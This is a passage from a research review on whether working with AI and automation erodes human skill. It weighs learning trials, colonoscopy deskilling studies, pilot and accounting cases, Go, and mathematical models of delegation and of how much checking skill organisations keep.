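People who realised they were learning less could change how they used the AI. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a related kind of self-knowledge with 1,237 people. Some predicted how long each of 24 short tasks would take, both alone and with AI. Others did the tasks, either alone or with AI.

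People expected AI to save about 68 seconds per task. It saved no detectable time overall, though it saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. People predicted their time working alone accurately on average, but tasks with AI took almost a minute longer than they predicted. Yet those who used AI rated their effort 0.6 points lower on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake saved effort for saved time, and call the result a speedup illusion.

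This shows that people misjudge what they gain from AI on tasks of under five minutes. It doesn't show whether they notice their own reliance, because most of the people who made predictions didn't do the tasks, and nobody took an unaided test afterwards. Yu and colleagues also propose a loop in which overestimating the savings leads to more AI use, which leads to worse estimates, but they did not follow anyone over time.

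Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the AI, and the answers largely matched the chat logs. Of the 37 who reported no use, 84% had sent no messages. People can therefore report how they used AI, but judging how that use affected their learning seems harder. The Turkish pupils who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were more realistic. The AI group rated its own learning lower than the other group rated theirs, and some said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. But they gave these ratings after the quiz had shown them the gaps, so an unaided test may be what makes people notice them.

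### Cases where AI help left people more able

The best-known gain comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond's study of 5,172 customer-support agents. The agents' firm introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during live conversations. Skeptic's *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* reports that agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, and that newer and less skilled agents gained the most. When the assistant went down, agents who had been using it kept part of their improvement.

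Outages make a good test because nobody can prepare for them. However, they were not randomly assigned as in a trial, and working without suggestions for a short while is different from losing them for good. New agents also improve with experience, so the researchers had to separate that improvement from what agents learned from the AI. Skeptic calls the outage evidence suggestive, which seems right.

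Randomised trials have found gains too. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in Fan's account, gave an AI assistant to some of 211 people, then tested everyone unaided under supervision. Those given the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 people practise empathic communication. An AI that assessed and guided each person's attempts improved their skill by 0.98 standard deviations, a very large effect.

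*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reports a trial with 274 people in which mathematics help written by ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% with no help. In *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor in Schools Can Improve Learning Outcomes* (2024), pupils in four high-school classes who did interactive English homework with GPT-4 improved more in grammar than those who did traditional homework.

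Some trials have detected no effect on unaided performance. Another researcher named Fan, with colleagues (2025), found in a trial of 117 participants that ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what participants learned.

### What separates the gains from the losses

Hints seem to do less harm than answers. Bastani and colleagues provide the strongest evidence because they randomly assigned pupils to the open chatbot or the tutor. But the tutor had teachers' input as well as instructions to give hints, so their trial can't show that the hints alone made the difference.

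In Liu and colleagues' second trial, people who mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the test problems, while people who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group's 77%. But these people chose how to use the AI, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people who made each choice. People who had the AI and reported not using it solved 89%, 12 points more than the comparison group, which had no AI. Those two groups had done almost the same thing, so much of the difference in their scores probably reflects who was in them. The three easy problems at the start of the trial had not revealed this difference between the groups.

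Full answers are not always harmful, since people learned mathematics from worked solutions that ChatGPT wrote. This is hard to reconcile with Richardson and colleagues' claim that seeing finished work is no substitute for attempting it, unless studying a solution can amount to attempting the problem. In a result similar to Shen and Tamkin's, Contractor and Reyes found that people who used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

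Results also depend on what the comparison group had instead of AI. The 17% gain was measured against people who got no help. In Liu and colleagues' fraction trials, the comparison group saw a correct solution after every mistake, and in Shen and Tamkin's study, it had web search, instructions and the error messages. An AI can leave people worse off if it replaces useful practice, but the same AI could leave them better off if they would otherwise have been stuck.

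Feedback may explain much of the rest. Kumar and colleagues' participants got comments on their own attempts, and a support agent sees at once how a customer takes a reply. A pupil who copies an answer gets no information about what the pupil would have got wrong. Still, making learners do more of the thinking doesn't always help. Alsaiari and colleagues (2026), another trial in Fan's review, found that students were more likely to revise their work after specific directions than after prompts to reflect on it, with odds about three times as high. Beginners often could not turn the prompts into action. (That trial's reported outcome was revision, so it doesn't tell us how well the students later worked alone.)

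Being a beginner could make AI help either more useful or more harmful to learning. New support agents had the most to learn from good suggestions, but beginners also need the most practice, which they may miss when they use AI. Shen and Tamkin found lower average scores with AI at every level of coding experience, but everyone in their trial was new to Trio and only four people had less than four years' experience.

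No single trial has varied all of these factors. Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance. In a review that Fan cites, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that only 21% of 56 studies were large enough to meet minimum standards of statistical power.

### From a short trial to an established skill

Experienced evaluators have usually spent years acquiring the skill that AI now makes less necessary, but almost everyone in these studies was still learning. A low score therefore usually means that a person learned less, and it cannot show that an expert would forget. Some people in Liu and colleagues' trials already knew fractions, and they cannot have forgotten them in ten minutes. They probably scored lower because they had missed some warm-up or stopped trying as hard.

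An effect measured over ten minutes also can't be multiplied to estimate the effect over a career. If it comes from low motivation, it may be gone by the next morning, but Liu and colleagues tested people too soon to know. If it comes from missed practice, it could grow for as long as people go without practice, though experts may lose the skill slowly because they learned it so thoroughly, or may maintain it through other parts of their job. Extrapolating from these results with a mathematical model requires an assumption about how the effects of successive sessions add up.

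Researchers would have to follow working professionals for months or years to detect the loss of an expert skill, using the unaided tests and the by-hand comparison group described earlier. The comparison group matters more over that time because skills also change with age and with shifts in the work. The nearest evidence comes from doctors, pilots and others who have long worked with automation.

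## Skill loss over months and years of automated work

More than a century ago, psychologists were already measuring how people lose unused skills. In the usual experiment, people learn a task, stop doing it for days or months, and are tested again. These studies give a rough idea of how fast a skill can fade, but people who work with automation rarely stop working altogether.

### How fast unused skills fade

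The standard summary of research on skill loss is *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, a 1998 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Arthur and colleagues. They estimated that people lose almost no skill within a day of training and about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. After a loss that large, the average person would do worse than about 92% of people did before the break.

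Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, reprints their results by length of disuse.

| Time without practice | Results pooled | Average change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
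| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | −1.27 |

The loss does not grow steadily with time. People who had stopped for less than a week seem to have lost as much skill as people who had stopped for most of a year. One person's skill at one task cannot decline this way, but the studies of short and long breaks used different tasks, so the rows differ in more than time. Half of the results come from breaks of a week or less, and only three come from breaks of more than a year.

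Skill loss depended heavily on the type of task. Arthur and colleagues, as quoted in Bet On It's *Forgetting*, found an average loss of 1.00 standard deviations on tasks scored for accuracy and 0.32 on tasks scored for speed. Losses were close to half a standard deviation smaller on physical tasks than on cognitive ones. People also lost less when the later test resembled the original training. These results are discouraging for evaluators, whose work is cognitive and depends on accuracy.

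Tatel repeated the analysis on research from the same period but included only skills that involve movement. Accuracy fell by 0.13 standard deviations after a break of a week or less, rather than by 1.01. After adding newer studies, Tatel estimates that accuracy falls by 0.08 standard deviations a month, and *Procedural skill retention and decay* gives the same rate. At that rate, someone who finished training at the 90th percentile would fall to about the 61st after nine to twelve months. But the length of the break explained only about 14% of the variation between results, so it is a poor guide to how much of a particular skill a person will lose.

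Other reviews also find wide variation. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* pooled 111 results from research relevant to workplaces and found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations, with no clear linear relationship to the length of the break. After a year, beginners in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* kept an estimated 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors, though the plausible range for the second estimate was 25% to 92%.

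This research also has limited relevance here because most studies of skill decay in health workers test novices or recent graduates, according to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*. Someone with twenty years of practice probably forgets more slowly.

### Detection without AI in four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for growths while drawing it back. Some of those growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI aids analyze the video and draw a box around anything that looks like a growth.

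Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI aid at the end of 2021. The clinics were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies from about three months before the AI arrived with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 procedures after the change to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

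Before the doctors started using the AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

Lack of practice is a weak explanation for this. The doctors did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the later period, not far below the 795 in the earlier one. It is unlikely that people with decades of experience forgot within three months how to spot a growth, when they were still working without AI on about half of their patients.

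Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was marking growths, and another in which readers of breast scans detected less when they expected a computer's help. Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze responses to false-positive computer-aided detection prompts during colonoscopy*, tracked the eyes of nine senior doctors during 42 live procedures. False alarms drew the doctors' gaze 65% of the time and typically held it for about 1.1 seconds. A doctor used to following the AI's boxes might search less actively without them. Luo and colleagues did not test this, but if it is right, the change is a habit of attention, which doctors might break much faster than they could relearn a skill.

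### Objections to the Polish study

The study included only nineteen doctors, and much of the fall came from the five women, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The fourteen men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. Rates also fell most at the two clinics where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. That might explain why the rate fell further at some clinics than at others, but it does less to explain why it fell at all four.

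Patients in the later group were also younger, with a median age of 59 compared with 62, and more of them were men. Adenomas are less common in younger people and more common in men. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they grouped age in this analysis only as under 60 or 60 and over. They could not fully adjust for the reason for the colonoscopy, which was missing for 37% of patients.

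Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 makes the comparison harder still, because it freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, including those done with AI. Patients who had been waiting may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that age and sex don't capture. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as another possible explanation. Apart from this study, the review found no direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

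Part of the fall in detection on AI-free days may reflect a change in the patients rather than a loss of skill. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, down from the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier, even though a pooled analysis of 20 trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have got worse and the AI did not make up for it. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, and argue that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because using it had already weakened the doctors in the unaided group. The data fit either explanation. Luo and colleagues point out that trials in ordinary practice have not consistently found that AI raises detection, so the low detection rate with AI in Poland is less surprising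 than the pooled figure suggests.

The researchers also had no data on withdrawal times, meaning how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope. Doctors who hurry see less, so if they sped up on AI-free days, detection would fall without any loss of ability. The harm to patients would be the same, but a clinic could fix the problem by timing the inspections.

The study's other outcomes are weaker evidence against a real loss of skill than they look. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that critics find such a loss hard to reconcile with the fact that neither adenomas per colonoscopy nor advanced adenomas fell significantly. But adenomas per colonoscopy fell 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost exactly the same proportion as the detection rate. The fall missed statistical significance (p = 0.071) because the count varies so much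 between patients. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed level at about 6 per 100 colonoscopies. That is mildly reassuring, though with so few of them the study could not have ruled out a fall of nearly half.

Doctors in these clinics probably found adenomas in a smaller share of their unaided colonoscopies, and the fall is too large to dismiss as noise. The cause is much less certain. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

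### Norwegian doctors who gave up the aid

A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then completely without it again, aiming for at least 100 procedures in each phase. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 millimetres or more.

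| | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds after, relative to before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

Pedersen and colleagues expected that using the AI would teach doctors to find more polyps on their own, but they detected neither a gain nor a loss. Among the experienced doctors, three did better after using the AI than before, and three did worse. The less experienced group had better raw percentages afterwards, but their later patients were older, and the gain disappears after adjustment.

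This design is better for finding a lasting loss, and the result makes a large loss less likely but doesn't exclude a moderate one. The bottom of the interval for experienced doctors corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as big as the drop in Poland. The trial also had no group that worked without AI throughout. The less experienced doctors' final phase came on average 17 months after their first, and people early in a career may improve in that time anyway, so a flat result could mean that AI prevented some learning. Three of the seven did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase. Doctors also judged polyp size by eye, whereas the Polish study counted adenomas confirmed in the laboratory.

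Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. If they are right, the weakening may wear off once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a change in attention better than a loss of skill.

This explanation has at least two problems. First, the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the AI than without it, and some of them disliked its alerts. They may never have come to depend on it, so they would have had nothing to recover from. Second, a Japanese hospital saw no decline in detection without AI, even though AI and unaided procedures ran side by side there, much as in Poland. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 matched patients over three years at the hospital,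 which had installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand continued to improve, and the weaker ones showed no significant change.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, calls it a "reassuring signal". The result is reassuring, but three years is long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary experience, which could mask a loss of skill. Together, the three studies show at most that using AI can coincide with worse unaided detection within months, though it often doesn't. Nobody has yet shown that the effect persists after doctors stop using AI.

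### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation for far longer than doctors have. They spend most of a flight supervising an autopilot and a flight computer, and must be able to fly by hand when those fail. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that their manual handling was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand, following an exact path down to the runway. According to Gan and Gan, recent practice predicted the pilots' performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did.

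If that relationship is causal, a long career does not protect a skill the pilot no longer uses, but a fairly small amount of regular practice might. But both studies compare different pilots at one point in time, so neither shows the same pilot getting worse. Pilots on short routes land more often than pilots on long routes, and pilots who enjoy flying by hand may choose to do it more and may always have been better at it.

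Casner and colleagues (2014) studied which skills had faded in pilots used to cockpit automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, but they had trouble with the thinking that goes with it. According to Margondai and colleagues, the pilots had become worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, and their minds wandered more.

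One likely reason is the general difference Arthur and colleagues found between physical and cognitive tasks. Holding an aircraft steady is a heavily rehearsed skill with constant feedback, since the pilot can see the nose drift and correct it. Working out where the aircraft will be in five minutes, or why two instruments disagree, means holding several facts in mind and combining them in a way that may never have come up before. An error can go unnoticed for some time.

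The other likely reason is that a flight computer keeps track of position and works out the route as well as moving the controls, so the pilot doesn't need to do these things from minute to minute. A pilot may still land by hand now and then, but almost never has to navigate a whole flight mentally. The mind-wandering suggests that some of what looks like faded skill may instead be the loss of situation awareness described earlier.

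Code reviewers face a similar division between reading changes, which they still practise daily, and working out from scratch how to make one.

### When an organisation gives up its software

Organisations seldom remove automation that works, so there are few chances to see what their staff can still do without it. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes an accounting firm that stopped using software that automated the accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. Staff then found that they no longer knew how to do parts of the work themselves. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss, because the software had kept producing acceptable accounts.

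This is a single case, reconstructed from people's accounts, and nobody tested the staff's skills before the software arrived, so we can't use it to estimate how fast skills are lost. But it illustrates how a loss can stay hidden while the software works, as with the engineer and the automated checker in Gan and Gan's example. The clinics in Poland had a milder form of the same problem, and found out only because their trial happened to include days without the AI.

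### Six months of AI use at a German campus

Very few studies have followed chatbot users over time. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times in about six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. By the last survey, all respondents used ChatGPT, and their most common routine was to think first, search the internet, ask ChatGPT and then work further on the answer.

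The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, and people joined and left between them, so some of the rise in daily use could come from a change in who answered. Respondents were volunteers, there was no comparison group, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. Most of the data were self-reports of habits and confidence.

The study also included four mathematical problems. The share of correct answers fell from 95.2% on the easiest to 47.8% on the hardest, and people were much too confident about the hardest. This decline is from easy problems to hard ones, not over the six months, though a quick reading of the paper could suggest otherwise. The percentages for the three easier problems also fit a group of 21 people, while the one for the hardest fits 23, so they may not come from the same respondents. People could use ChatGPT on all four problems, so the study provides no evidence on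 whether they could do less without it. It does document how quickly a group of willing users made AI part of their routine.

### Calculators, Go and the argument that people adapt

People have worried about the mental effects of new tools since Plato complained about writing, and the worry has often been wrong. Margondai and colleagues present the evidence against it fairly. The largest meta-analysis they cite, of 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults, found that those who used more technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. Two others, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that pupils who used calculators got better at calculation and problem-solving.

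These results are good evidence against the idea that tools make people generally less intelligent, but much weaker evidence about what happens to a particular skill once a tool takes it over. An older person can keep a sharp mind and still be unable to find the way across town without a phone. Margondai and colleagues also cite research linking habitual use of satellite navigation to worse spatial memory and a steeper decline in it over three years. The studies of older adults are also harder to interpret because people whose minds are already failing tend to give up on new devices. The calculator studies took place in classrooms, where a teacher can make sure that pupils still learn arithmetic, and few workplaces have anyone in that role.

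Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI might break the pattern because it composes and reasons for people, while older tools stored information and calculated. They call this a hypothesis, and the evidence in this section doesn't support a stronger claim. Some of the older evidence for harm is also in doubt, since a famous 2011 finding that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up has repeatedly failed to replicate.

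Go provides the best example of experts who improved. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021. Move quality, as graded by a superhuman program, rose after such programs appeared, and players tried more moves that nobody had played before. Some of the improvement may come from memorised openings, but the finding is hard to reconcile with a simple view that working with a better machine makes people worse.

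Go professionals are unusual, though, in that they study with the AI and then compete without it, against opponents who punish mistakes. They get detailed feedback on their own attempts and constant unaided practice, with a strong reason to do well. An engineer who approves AI-written code has the AI present all the time, may never hear about the faults that got through, and has no regular competition that requires working without it. The Go result is strong evidence that people can learn from a superhuman system. It fits the gains from feedback in the shorter trials, and it suggests that how people use the AI matters more than how good the AI is.

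Another, more general argument is that people and institutions adapt by dropping skills they no longer need, learning new ones, and practising the old ones if losing them starts to cause trouble. Much of this is true. A faded skill is a problem only if someone will need it. Nobody is worse off because few accountants can use a slide rule, and developers who review less of an agent's code may have become better at planning its work.

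But people can adapt only to a loss that they know about. The accounting firm discovered its loss when the software was gone. In aviation, where investigators examine crashes thoroughly, the American regulator noticed an increase in manual handling errors and in 2013 encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more. Gan and Gan report that three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots did so. AI oversight has fewer signals of this kind that skills are declining. Adaptation also takes time, and people may need the skill before they have adapted.

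The table below lists the studies of people who used automated aids at work or over a long period in everyday life. None of them both tested the same people before and after they used the aid and compared them with a group that worked without it throughout.

| Study | People | Exposure | Measure without the aid | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced doctors | About 3 months, with AI on some days | Share of colonoscopies with an adenoma found | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Patients and number of procedures changed at the same time |
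| Pedersen and colleagues | 13 doctors, 6 of them experienced | One phase of AI use, then none | Share with a polyp of 5 mm or more found | No detectable lasting change | Could have missed a fall of about 5 points |
| Okumura and colleagues | Doctors at one hospital; 4,712 patients | Up to 3 years, with AI in half the rooms | Adenoma detection | No decline | Ordinary learning could hide a loss |
| Ebbatson and colleagues | Airline pilots | Careers with automation | Manual flying in a simulator | Related to recent flying | Compares different pilots |
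| Casner and colleagues | Airline pilots | Careers with automation | Manual control and cognitive skills | Cognitive skills weaker than manual control | No record of the same pilots' earlier skill |
| Haslbeck and Hoermann | 126 airline pilots | Careers with automation | Precision approach flown by hand | Recent practice the stronger predictor | Compares different pilots |
| Rinta-Kahila and colleagues | Staff of one accounting firm | Years of using the software | None; staff described what they could no longer do | Lost skill came to light after withdrawal | One case, with no earlier test |
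| Hümmer and colleagues | 21, 36 and 23 students and staff | About 6 months | None | AI use rose; no evidence on skill | Self-report, with a changing sample |

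## Models of how reliance and skill change together

Long-term studies can't yet show how years of working with AI affect people's skill and their reliance on it, so several researchers have built mathematical models. They make assumptions about how practice builds skill, how disuse erodes it and why people hand work to a machine, then work out the consequences. These models can show that an outcome is possible and which assumptions it depends on, but not how fast real evaluators lose skill, because nobody has measured the rates the models would need.

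### Delegating a fixed share of the work

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who faces a long series of similar tasks, does some of them alone and delegates the rest to an AI. The person's skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect work without help. The share of tasks that the person delegates is *p*. Skill changes over time according to

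$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \theta(1-\theta)\big[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta\, p\,\theta\big].$$

The term (1 − *p*)(1 − θ) represents learning from practice, which grows with the share of tasks the person still does alone and shrinks as the person improves and has fewer mistakes to learn from. The term Δ*p*θ represents forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks delegated and with how much skill the person has to lose. Δ sets the strength of forgetting. The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows change near either end. Huang and Vishnoi chose this factor for its mathematical properties and do not claim that people learn exactly this way.

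Suppose an employer fixes the share. Skill then settles at the level where learning and forgetting cancel out:

$$\theta = \frac{1-p}{1-p+\Delta p}.$$

With Δ = 2, a person who delegates 20% of tasks ends up with a skill of 0.67, compared with 0.33 at 50% and 0.11 at 80%. A beginner and an expert who delegate the same share end up at the same level. With Δ = 1, the three skill levels would be 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, so the results depend heavily on Δ, and nobody knows its value.

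### When reliance responds to performance

Most people decide for themselves how much to delegate, and they delegate more when the AI does better than they do. Huang and Vishnoi represent this with a second equation, in which θ<sub>a</sub> is the AI's skill:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \kappa\, p(1-p)\big[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2\big].$$

(1 − θ)² measures how badly the person does alone, and (1 − θ<sub>a</sub>)² measures how badly the AI does. The person delegates more when they do worse than the AI and less when they do better. κ sets how quickly the person's habits respond, and *p*(1 − *p*) keeps the share between 0 and 1.

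Together, the two equations create a feedback loop. Someone who does worse than the AI delegates more, practises less and falls further behind, while the reverse happens to someone who does better. Almost everyone therefore eventually approaches either full skill with no delegation or no skill with full delegation, and skill no longer settles at a level in between.

A small difference in how much people delegate at the start can decide whether their skill grows or decays. Suppose Δ = 2 and two people each match an AI's skill of 0.5, but one delegates 30% of tasks and the other 36%. For the first person, the bracket in the skill equation is 0.7 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.05, so their skill rises above the AI's and they have a reason to delegate less. For the second, the bracket is 0.64 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.36 × 0.5 = −0.04, so their skill falls below the AI's and they have a reason to delegate more.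 At this level of skill, the dividing line is delegating one third of tasks.

If the AI's skill is raised to 0.8, the dividing line is 11% for a person with a skill of 0.8 and no higher for anyone less skilled. The person who started at 0.5 and delegated 30% was heading for full skill with the weaker AI, but now ends up with none. Huang and Vishnoi prove more generally that a better AI enlarges the set of starting points that lead to low skill, because it outperforms more people, which gives them a reason to delegate.

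A better AI also makes the problem harder to notice. Someone who starts out below the AI's level does better work with its help at first. In the model, this advantage over working alone ends by the time the person would have caught up with the AI through practice. Someone who starts at 0.4 would need 0.74 of the model's units of time to catch up with an AI at 0.5, but 5.1 units, about seven times as long, to catch up with one at 0.8.

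This result assumes that anyone who keeps practising will eventually outperform the AI, which is doubtful for a growing number of tasks. If the AI is better than any person could become, delegating produces better work indefinitely, and the only loss is the person's unaided skill, which still matters if the person is supposed to check the AI.

Huang and Vishnoi also changed several other assumptions, mostly in simulations, and still found two outcomes. People who overestimate the AI are more likely to end up with low skill. If people learn something by studying the AI's answers, the low-skill outcome improves but doesn't disappear. For example, if learning from the AI is half as strong as forgetting and the AI's skill is 0.8, the user's skill would settle at 0.27 instead of zero. The feedback weakens when the quality of the AI's work depends on the user's skill, as it might for an engineer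 who has to specify a task precisely. It vanishes if AI-assisted work is only as good as what the user could do alone.

In the basic model, people do tasks and someone grades every answer, but few evaluators can count on such complete grading. Huang and Vishnoi leave separate stages, such as review and verification, to future work.

### When people copy each other

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) models a population whose members imitate whoever seems to be doing well. The population can have two stable states, one with little AI use and high skill and one with much AI use and low skill. As more people use AI, their work becomes more alike and loses value, which draws some of them back to working without it. The two states appear only if skill loss has a stronger effect than this loss of value. If people keep most of their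 skill without practice, skill loss has the weaker effect and only one stable state remains. Originality probably matters less in checking work than in producing it, so the pull back to working without AI may be weak among evaluators.

The population adopts AI more readily than it gives it up. In an example where an expert's work is worth 1, most people adopt AI once its benefit reaches about 0.93 and keep it until the benefit falls to about 0.33. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, explains why in a closely related model. A person who stops using AI has to work with whatever skill is left, and colleagues see little reason to follow until that person has relearned the job. In the simplest version of the model, the point at which a population returns to independent work therefore depends on how fast people relearn, not on how fast they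 forgot. A period of low prices can leave a population relying on AI even after prices go back up.

Lambiotte also shows that two populations with the same average skill and the same share of AI users can end up in opposite states, depending on how much of the skill belongs to people who still work without AI. An organisation that tracked only its average score could miss this.

### An organisation that chooses how much skill to keep

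Nobody in these models plans ahead. Gan and Gan instead model an organisation that knows skill fades and decides how much checking skill to pay for, so their result doesn't depend on anyone being careless.

They assume that human skill and an automated checker supply separate evidence about whether an output is faulty, and that the evidence adds up. In terms of sensitivity, d′,

$$d'^2 = \text{baseline} + \text{human skill} + \text{checker},$$

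where the baseline is what people could detect without training for the task. If reviewers reject 5% of sound work, the share of faults they detect is Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion.

This formula shows why a better checker lowers the value of human skill as long as the checker is working. Suppose reviewers on their own detect 50% of errors. One more unit of skill raises that to 61%. With the weakest checker in Gan and Gan's example, the same extra unit raises detection from 72% to 79%, and with the strongest, from 99.6% to 99.7%. The training costs the same in each case, so an organisation with an excellent checker has little reason to pay for it except to prepare for the checker failing.

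Gan and Gan simulate three organisations that differ only in their checkers. Each organisation loses 15% of its skill per period unless it pays for practice or training, and each bears the full cost of the errors it misses. After a long time operating normally, the checker fails.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection with checker working | When it first fails | After 1 period | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
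|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

People with no training for the task would catch 12.6% of errors, so the organisation with the best checker has kept very little skill. It starts retraining at once and nearly catches up within ten periods, but most errors get through at first.

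That organisation may still have made a reasonable choice. Over a long run that includes checker failures, it misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weakest checker misses 15.0%. Its costs are also lower. It does worse only during failures, when it misses 41.3% of errors compared with 23.0%. The long-run averages assume that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working. That assumption could be wrong if an attacker waited for a failure, or if a software change that broke the checker also introduced faults.

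An organisation that doesn't pay for all the damage it causes will keep even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm would catch 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it.

Gan and Gan chose all these rates for illustration, so a period does not represent a week or a month, and the 21.5% figure is not a forecast for any real team. The simulation does show that, under these assumptions, an organisation can foresee the loss of skill, account for its full cost and still choose it.

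### When skill and the checker are complements

In this example, human skill and the checker are substitutes, so improving one lowers the value of improving the other. Gan and Gan prove that this always holds in their formula if reviewers reject more than 2.28% of sound work. Under a stricter limit on rejecting sound work, the two can be complements, so that a better checker makes skill more valuable. This happens only while reviewers and checker together detect fewer than half of the errors. With a 1% limit, they must detect between 3.9% and 28.5%. In that range, the evidence for most faults falls well short of the cut-off for rejecting an output. More evidence from either source brings those faults closer to the cut-off, where a little extra evidence increases detection the most.

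Few organisations would rely on such poor detection, so this exception may not matter much in practice. Once a checker can detect at least half of the errors without trained reviewers, improving the checker leads the organisation to invest less in skill at any limit.

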